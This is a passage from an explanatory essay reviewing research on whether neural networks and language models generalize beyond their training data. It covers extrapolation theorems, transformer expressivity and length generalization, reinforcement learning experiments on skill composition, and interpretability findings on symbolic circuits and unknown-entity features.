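Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line already accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output just outside the training data.

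Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that fits it well continues roughly along the line y = 2x − 1. It gives about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would not correct these errors.

A function that equals x² up to 1 and follows the straight line afterwards fits every example, so the data alone don't show that the network is wrong. People answer 9 because "multiply x by itself" is the shorter rule, and Solomonoff's learner would favor it for the same reason. The ReLU network has a different built-in bias, toward continuing in a straight line.

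A network extrapolates well when the kind of function it tends to learn suits the task. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn a linear function everywhere if the training examples cover every direction. The guarantee no longer holds if some combinations are missing, as when every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert. When they replaced the ReLUs with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

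Other theorems show that extrapolation can work far from the data. The standard guarantee limits the error on new data to the error on familiar data plus a penalty for how much the two kinds of data differ, so more training examples of the same kind never remove the penalty. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves a better guarantee for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behavior in one region determines their behavior elsewhere. If such a function is smooth enough and the examples are free of noise, the error outside the training region shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows.

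The required smoothness rises quickly with distance. In one version of the theorem, the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Extending that guarantee from 1.5 times the training range to 3 times requires the function to be about 12 times smoother by Adcock and colleagues' measure. The theorem covers deep networks, but it concerns the best-fitting network in a specially designed family, and ordinary training might not find that network.

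### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can gather information from other positions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same number of consecutive steps however long the input is.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), Kolaitis and Sengupta survey what a transformer can compute in one pass. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not evaluating a long logical formula or tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*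 (2024), transformers that had to combine such shuffles in one pass mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. The table shows how the model's power grows with the number of steps for an input of length n. The results assume slightly different versions of the transformer.

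| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything computable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) contains the proof for P. Such proofs typically have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes down each of the machine's moves. To determine what a cell contains, it finds the machine's last visit to that cell in this record and reads the symbol written then.

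A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. A transformer that imitated one could therefore run a program given in its prompt, even one unlike anything in its training data, without any change to its weights.

### What training finds

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Researchers study that question by training a transformer on short inputs and testing it on longer ones, which is called length generalization.

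Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) analyze an idealized learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. The learner picks a transformer that gives the right answers on inputs up to half the maximum length and is close to the simplest that does, judged by properties such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. They prove that for a certain class of tasks, this learner eventually gets the longer inputs right too. The class includes every task that can be solved in C-RASP, a small language whose programs mostly count symbols and compare the counts.

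Checking whether a string contains more a's than b's takes one comparison in C-RASP. No C-RASP program solves PARITY, the task of checking whether the number of a's is even, at every length. Both tasks belong to TC⁰, so a transformer could represent either. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers with ordinary training generalized to longer inputs on the tested problems that C-RASP can express, but not on the others.

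A guarantee that holds "eventually" may be of little practical use. If a string can contain at most 50 a's, C-RASP can express PARITY by listing the 26 even counts from 0 to 50, yet transformers still fail to generalize. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Their upper limit on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the maximum number of a's. The limit grows far more slowly for checking whether there are more than 50 a's, because the program only has to store the number 50. An upper limit doesn't prove that training needs that many examples, but they found that transformers did generalize much better on the easier task.

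Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, a transformer can be guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. A transformer could represent a procedure for harder problems, but the idealized learner would keep failing on some longer inputs.

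Kraus and colleagues also prove that a different way of writing the steps removes the limit. The model gives every memory cell its own label and records each change of value, such as "from 1 to 0". It can then work out a cell's current value by counting the changes in each direction, without finding the latest entry. Small transformers trained on PARITY with strings of up to 30 symbols solved strings of up to 60 when they recorded changes this way, but failed with a conventional record. The full method needs more labels as problems get longer, and it is not obvious how to express most real problems in this form.

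### Which of Chollet's premises survive

The mathematics counts most strongly against the premise that a static network can only look things up. A processor's circuits are static too, and a transformer with frozen weights can in principle run any program if it has enough room to write out intermediate steps. Even in a single pass, it can do arithmetic by computing the answer rather than looking it up. Trained networks may still usually look things up, but that is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from their weights being frozen.

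The premise that a network is a fitted curve still holds. The x² example shows that such a curve can go wrong beyond the data, but Adcock and colleagues' theorem shows that this failure is not inevitable. Whether the curve continues correctly depends on how well the assumptions built into the network suit the task.

These mathematical results neither prove nor disprove Chollet's conclusion that networks fail at tasks with no direct equivalent in their training data. The length-generalization theorems guarantee success on inputs longer than any in training, but those inputs are still instances of a task the network was trained on. His related claim, that networks approximate procedures such as addition without learning them, has more support, because a network may be able to represent a procedure that training never finds.

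## Experiments on models whose training data are fully known

Outsiders cannot tell how different a test question is from a commercial model's training data. Public tests can overlap with training data, as researchers have found for HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used programming tests.

When researchers write the whole training set themselves, they can measure how far each question is from the training data. In an early experiment of this kind, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a few families of mathematical functions. The models picked the right family from examples in a prompt almost perfectly, but failed on functions outside those families.

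### Programs near to and far from the training data

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained small transformers to write arithmetic programs. Each program computes a result from one number, x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no constants, but a program can build them, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1. Voigt and colleagues generated every program with up to six operations and discarded those that rarely gave valid numbers, which left about 7 million. In each test, a model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them all.

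They measured distance between programs in two ways. To compare behavior, they calculated each program's output at evenly spaced values of x, rescaled the results so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed them to 32 numbers. To compare structure, they split each program's formula into small overlapping pieces and compressed the counts of those pieces to 32 numbers. For example, the programs x + x and (x + x) + (x − x) behave identically but differ in structure. Neither measure depends on the network being tested, which avoids the circularity in Bonnasse-Gahot's measure of distance.

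For each measure, Voigt and colleagues found the center of all the programs and drew a boundary around the 80% closest to it. They trained models on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on programs outside it and on unseen programs inside it.

| Test programs | Solved in one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar behavior | 13.1% | 35.9% |
| Unfamiliar behavior | 13.1% | 36.6% |
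| Familiar structure | 18.8% | 41.6% |
| Unfamiliar structure | 13.0% | 30.5% |

The model found the formula as often as usual when a curve looked unlike any in training, as long as a formula with a familiar structure could produce it. When the formula's structure was unfamiliar, the success rate fell by about 30%. In a related test, the training and test programs came from the same overall range but in different proportions. The unfamiliar programs that the models solved were on average closer to a training example than the ones they failed.

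Voigt and colleagues conclude that such models mostly perform "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" between known examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. A system that could only retrieve should have done worse on unfamiliar behavior. The drop from 18.8% to 13.0% is also far from the complete failure that Chollet's fourth step predicts. Ruthenis's view that competence fades with distance from known problems fits the structural result better.

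The success rates also depend on a lenient test design. The main data set kept different formulas for the same function, so a test function could also appear in the training data under another formula. When Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest formula for each function, the best one-try score fell from about 30% to about 2%, and unfamiliar structure cut the success rate by more than half. They also used a tenth as many training programs in this version, so removing the alternative formulas may not explain the whole drop.

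Voigt and colleagues recommend combining networks with evolutionary search, which mutates programs and keeps the better ones, but they did not test such a system, so the experiment does not show what search would add. They went no further than letting the model submit up to ten candidates, which raised all the scores, but most of the structural gap remained. They also did not let the models reason in steps before answering.

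### When step-by-step reasoning fails

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought reasoning, or reasoning in steps, by training models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation, called R here, shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem asked for two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate string before the answer.

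The models were right 100% of the time on pairs of operations that had appeared in training. When they had trained on R then R, R then S, and S then R, they got 0.01% right on S then S. They wrote a correct intermediate step every time but almost always gave a wrong final answer. When a test included an operation they had never seen, they got nothing right.

A model could also give correct answers while writing steps that didn't match the request. R and S give the same result in either order. When a model trained only on R then S was asked for S then R, it wrote its steps in the trained order, so it scored 100% on its answers and 0% on its reasoning.

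Changes in length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the trained length. Models trained on problems with a given number of steps failed on problems with a different number. This fits the theoretical limits on length generalization. Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. Insertions did the most damage, and changes to the letters or the names of operations mattered more than changes to the other words. Some of this is unsurprising, because replacing an operation's name removes information any solver would need.

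Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be "a mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. Their models did not learn S as a reusable operation, but the training set did little to encourage that. Because there were only three pairs to learn, memorizing each pair as a single fixed procedure fit the data as well as learning R and S separately, and nothing penalized memorization.

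The failure was also easy to repair. The models could handle the unseen pair after further training in which about 0.015% of the examples came from it. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also means that the models lacked very little. A person who had practiced S would need no examples to do it twice, but a system that could update its weights on a few new examples would have recovered from this failure quickly.

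### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The models in these two experiments learned by imitating correct examples. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which involves variation, evaluation and retention, as in Sutton's account of discovery. It might therefore let a model learn something that its examples did not contain. Researchers disagree about whether it does this or only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

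Most of the dispute uses a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance per try has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

Suppose one model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest, while another has a 1% chance per try on each of the 100. With one try per problem, the first model solves 60 and the second solves about one. With 256 tries, the first still solves 60, but the second solves about 92. High pass@1 indicates reliability, and high pass@k at large k indicates that the model can solve a wide range of problems at least occasionally.

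Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models were versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

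The same pattern appeared during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this check used only two problems. On this evidence, reinforcement learning selects among the base model's existing abilities and loses some of them.

A base model given hundreds of tries could hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 such problems the model had solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests, and the result there was the same.

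Yue and colleagues found that another kind of training, distillation, did widen a model's range. A smaller model that learned from solutions written by a stronger one outperformed its base model at every number of tries. A network can therefore acquire new methods through imitation, but this does not explain where the stronger model got them.

### Starting from zero successes

Reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty with a problem that the model never solves. The usual algorithm in these experiments, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It gives each attempt the score

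A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in 16 is right, it scores about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing.

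Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this problem by writing new puzzles and inventing a text language for the solutions, so neither could have been in any model's training data. The puzzles are part of DELTA, their set of programming problems, and are adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry colored tape. In one family of puzzles, the solution is a machine that accepts a tape only if it contains a certain color sequence. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries.

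Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no program was fully correct. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. This result is compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 4,000, so it does not prove that the model could never solve them. But a method the model would use so rarely is not available to it in practice. Since that method became a reliable skill, it is hard to describe the change as only making an existing ability more dependable.

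On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles closely resembled the target. Practice at recognizing color patterns helped the model learn to find color sequences, while equally difficult practice at treating colors as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carried over with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic versions of six problem types, the model solved 50–75% of slightly harder ones but less than 10% of the hardest. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two types it had practiced separately, up from almost none before training. It solved almost no problems that required a different kind of solution, such as those where the ball repeats the same path forever. Sun and colleagues call these "transformative",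 after Boden's term, but noticing a special case within known physics is a much smaller step than overturning a rule of chemistry.

Models did worse at combining skills on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics problems. Those that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in coding because a programmer can often join two working modules, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new idea about how the skills fit together.

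They also describe ProRL, another 2025 study, which reported that much longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. They say the gains appeared on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles about shapes made of letters. ProRL trained on a large mixture of problems, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement.

### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They first used ordinary next-token training to teach a language model a set of functions that change strings of letters, so that it could work out f(x) or g(x) for a given string. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another, and tested it on combinations it had not practiced.

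The model solved new pairs of functions, and also longer chains than any it had trained on. The skill carried over to a different task, but only if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions wasn't enough either. The model got better at each function but did not learn to combine them without practicing at least some simple combinations.

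They also think the evidence from pass@k is misleading. If a base model already solves most of a test within a few hundred tries, reinforcement learning can improve little on that test except reliability. In their measurements, reinforcement learning only reorders existing answers on tasks the base model does well, but does more than that on harder ones.

*Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of arithmetic problems. Its models learned the separate skills from worked examples and were then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. They improved a great deal if the worked examples had included some two-part chains, and not at all otherwise. Similarly, in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A model that first saw worked examples of combinations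 scored 40–48% before reinforcement learning and 50–61% after it.

The difficulty of the first practice problems may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues let their model practice on simple combinations, while *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning with longer chains. Suppose a model joins two steps correctly 10% of the time. A two-part chain has one join, so in 16 attempts the model has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. A five-part chain has four joins, and the model gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts, so 16 attempts will almost always include no success to learn from.

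Other experiments also indicate that a model has to learn the component skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned directly from worked examples of combined tasks scored 10.5% on combinations of a kind it had not practiced. A model that first learned the separate skills and was then trained on combined tasks with reinforcement learning scored 36.9%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and expressions with new shapes, but they stayed weak at one shape of nested expression.

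### Controlling the first stage of training as well

Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model, which must have seen many examples of combining steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed the uncertainty about what a model had already seen by training one from scratch on an invented language of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into certain strings, which can contract back into it. For example, if b can expand into dff, then dff can contract into b. The model first learned from random chains in which every step applied exactly one of these rules.

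During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to the single symbol it came from. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts that its training examples had never contained. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so it did not indicate which shortcuts were valid.

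The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of them within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how it did this because they could check every step against the rules of the language. The model first got better at using single rules. Later it began to use valid shortcuts, and by the end of training most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

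They compared this with a simpler method, training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. That model also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A lucky success can contain a bad step, which the model learns when it imitates the whole attempt. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed attempts, so over time it tends to remove them.

These shortcuts resemble the operation missing from the earlier search example. The model formed a larger unit from smaller steps, kept it and used it in other problems. It had no separate mechanism for creating such units, only a reward for right answers and a limit on output length. That limit also weakens the comparison with the base model, which might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time with more room to write.

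The model found the shortcuts reliably only if the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, contained runs of several contractions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the total number of contractions about the same but scattered them, the model found far fewer. It needed experience of short procedures as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

To test whether larger models behave the same way, Abdulsalam and colleagues taught the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 to simplify logic circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough to do one step at a time, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, with only 16 tries per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut it had never needed in training,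 replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, in seven of the nine circuits where they looked for it, so it probably hadn't just memorized a list of rewarded replacements.

### When new skills appear

These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model would almost never produce, if the model already has the component skills and some of its attempts earn a reward. If the model lacks those skills, more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that developers should first train such a model on examples of the missing skills. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controlled every stage of training, found that adding an intermediate stage of this kind beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on difficult unfamiliar problems, using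 the same total compute.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports this with a proof that, when a checker only marks final answers right or wrong, improving much on a base model can take exponentially many attempts in the worst case. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that a base model's pass@k is a good guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. In that study, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. This may be compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction, because their base models often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained ones.

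Chollet says that a network cannot assemble what it learned into a new program for a new problem. The models in these experiments did combine known steps into new procedures, but over thousands of updates to their weights and with a checker that had the right answers. This is evidence that deep learning as a training method can produce such procedures, but it doesn't show that a network with frozen weights can do so when given a new problem. Benson-Tilsen could also accept all of these results, since he never denied that such systems recombine what they have learned.

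### What small models can show about large ones

A success in a small model shows that the training method can produce an ability, because the researchers know the training examples did not contain it. A failure is weaker evidence. The largest network that Voigt and colleagues trained had eight layers, and Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on only a few operations on letters. Large models learn from far more varied text, and varied data can lead a network to learn reusable rules in cases where a narrow data set would let it memorize.

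Increasing model size alone did not remove the failures at the sizes tested. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion weights that they trained further. In Voigt and colleagues' experiment, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by a constant factor, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. Such trends may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

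The type of training may matter more than model size. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models on chains of three mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning on either single problems or chains of two. After training on single problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 58%. After training on chains of two, they scored 69% and 78%, so the smaller model trained on chains did better than the larger one trained on single problems.

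This also limits what Yue and colleagues' result implies about the strongest current systems. They studied open models after fairly short training, such as a programming model that had 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems. They left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggested that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might. The companies that train the largest models could run the same comparison on them, but outsiders would need access to both the base and finished models.

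## What researchers find inside networks

Researchers often cannot tell from behavior alone whether a network has learned a rule or a good substitute for one. In an open model, they can also inspect every weight and intermediate value. Some findings are correlational, meaning that a pattern inside the network goes along with a certain behavior. Researchers get causal evidence by changing the pattern and checking whether the behavior changes as predicted.

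### Copying, and representing a task

A transformer moves information between positions in a text through attention heads, and a large model has thousands of them. At each position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key at every position it can read from. It then computes

output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is a third list, the value at position j, and the weight aᵢⱼ is larger the better the query at i matches the key at j.

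In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic linked in-context learning to a type of attention head called the induction head. If a text contains "Zorvik Plenn" and later "Zorvik" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Zorvik" and makes "Plenn" more likely to come next. To identify these heads, researchers give a model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Nothing in the training data could supply the right continuation, so the head must be carrying out a procedure, though one that can only repeat something from the prompt.

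In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors. When a prompt contains pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", certain attention heads produce a list of numbers that represents the task of giving opposites. If researchers add that list to the model's internal values while it processes a prompt without examples, the model still tends to give opposites. This is causal evidence that the list represents the task, and it fits Chollet's view that in-context learning retrieves a stored function.

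### A circuit for rules about arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the answer depends only on the pattern of repeated words. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", "cloud fork cloud" and "tiger soap". The pattern is ABA, so the missing word is "tiger". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "soap". Llama3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, solved 95% of such problems after two examples when the words were drawn at random from its vocabulary.

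Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that solve the problem in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they register a match with the word in first place. They pass on mostly the position of the match, which works like the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the variables that ended the earlier examples to predict that A comes next.
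3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, "tiger".

To test this causally, they used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the last word has role A in one and role B in the other. They recorded a head's output on the ABB prompt and inserted it while the model processed the ABA prompt. A head that represented only the word should have had no effect, while one that represented the role should have pushed the model toward the ABB answer. They measured the push as

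s = (z′_B − z′_A) − (z_B − z_A)

where z_A and z_B are the model's scores for the two possible answers before the change, and z′_A and z′_B are the scores after it. A fairly small set of heads had the predicted effect.

Yang and colleagues then switched off the highest-scoring heads one after another, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to cause the same drop. Each of these tests used only 20 prompts, but together they are good evidence that the model depends on this circuit for this task.

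The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

They also found that the symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82) and mostly different from ordinary induction heads (0.13). This part of the evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a function vector in this task is the result of a computation on variables.

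### What makes a network learn the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. Each problem had one example and one unfinished sequence. Most of the networks were transformers with 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

To detect the mechanism, researchers averaged a network's internal values at the third word of the example, once over 1,000 ABA prompts and once over 1,000 ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the network's values and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means the network represents the rule separately from the words and uses it to answer.

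They varied the diversity of the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy:

| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 prompts: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All words: near 0% | No words: 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
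| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The networks trained on very few prompts failed on new ones. The networks whose words were tied to roles are more informative, because they did well on ordinary tests. If "lamp" appears only in role A, a network can recognize the ABA rule whenever an example ends in "lamp", without comparing any words.

Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by reversing the roles at test time, so that words that had appeared only as A in training appeared only as B, and vice versa. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks passed this test if no word had a fixed role in training and failed if every word did. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed even when every word had a fixed role, probably because learning thousands of separate associations is harder than learning to compare two words.

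Networks with small vocabularies eventually developed the mechanism if Li and Webb kept training them long after they reached high accuracy, but extra capacity delayed it. With a 50-word vocabulary, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, while a two-layer transformer with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96%. The larger network reached that accuracy much sooner, apparently because it had room to store a statistical shortcut and the smaller one did not.

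Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps. The results were similar for a task that required linking names to attributes, such as predicting "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob".

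Li and Webb set the diversity of the data, so they have causal evidence that it produced both the mechanism and the success on reversed roles. However, the small transformers reproduced only part of the circuit in Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating the internal values until the right word was in the place from which the network reads its answer.

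### Is this only retrieval?

These results show that a network can do more than store a table of remembered cases. Chollet could still call this circuit one of the small programs that he thinks LLMs store, and say that the prompt only retrieves it. That is hard to refute, because any general procedure learned in training counts as stored. A person's ability to spot a repeated word is stored in the same sense. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of repetition to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

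Chollet claims that deep learning can barely do the kind of abstraction that finds exactly shared structure and can start from two examples. The circuit is harder to reconcile with this claim, because Llama3-70B does this kind of abstraction, at least approximately. But the structure is about as simple as it could be, since the model only has to identify which two words are the same.

Neither experiment tested whether a network can construct a new kind of rule. Li and Webb's test problems used rules from training, and the words were new only in their combinations or roles. The experiments therefore provide evidence that a network can adapt to new symbols, but little evidence about whether it can do a task that needs a procedure it has never learned.

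### Noticing the unfamiliar

A system also has to detect when its knowledge does not fit, which is one of the four functions of a novelty mechanism. A generative model seems to offer an easy way to do this because it assigns a probability to any input, and an unfamiliar input should get a low one.

In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that using a generative model's probabilities to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in training. The house-number pictures are smoother and vary less, and such images can get a high probability even if the training data contain nothing like them.

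A biased coin shows how an input can have a high probability without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect a different coin.

A network may still contain a better signal than the probability it assigns. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognize.

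Researchers asked language models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features inside the models that were active almost only for known items or almost only for unknown ones. The best features worked for all four types of item and were in the middle layers. One known-item feature was active for "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-item feature was active for "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The unknown-item features were also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

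Ferrando and colleagues tested the features' causal effects by adding them to the model's internal values. When they strengthened the unknown-item feature, the 2-billion-weight chat model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-item feature instead, the model made up details about an invented player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-item feature works partly by reducing attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

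The models did not always make good use of this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown item, it leaned toward "yes". They also found a feature for uncertainty that was typically stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. Comparing its strength before one wrong and one right answer would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not alter this feature to test its effect, so the evidence is correlational.

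In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features made the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. This suggests that a model can make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact it needs.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model can keep this rate low by declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

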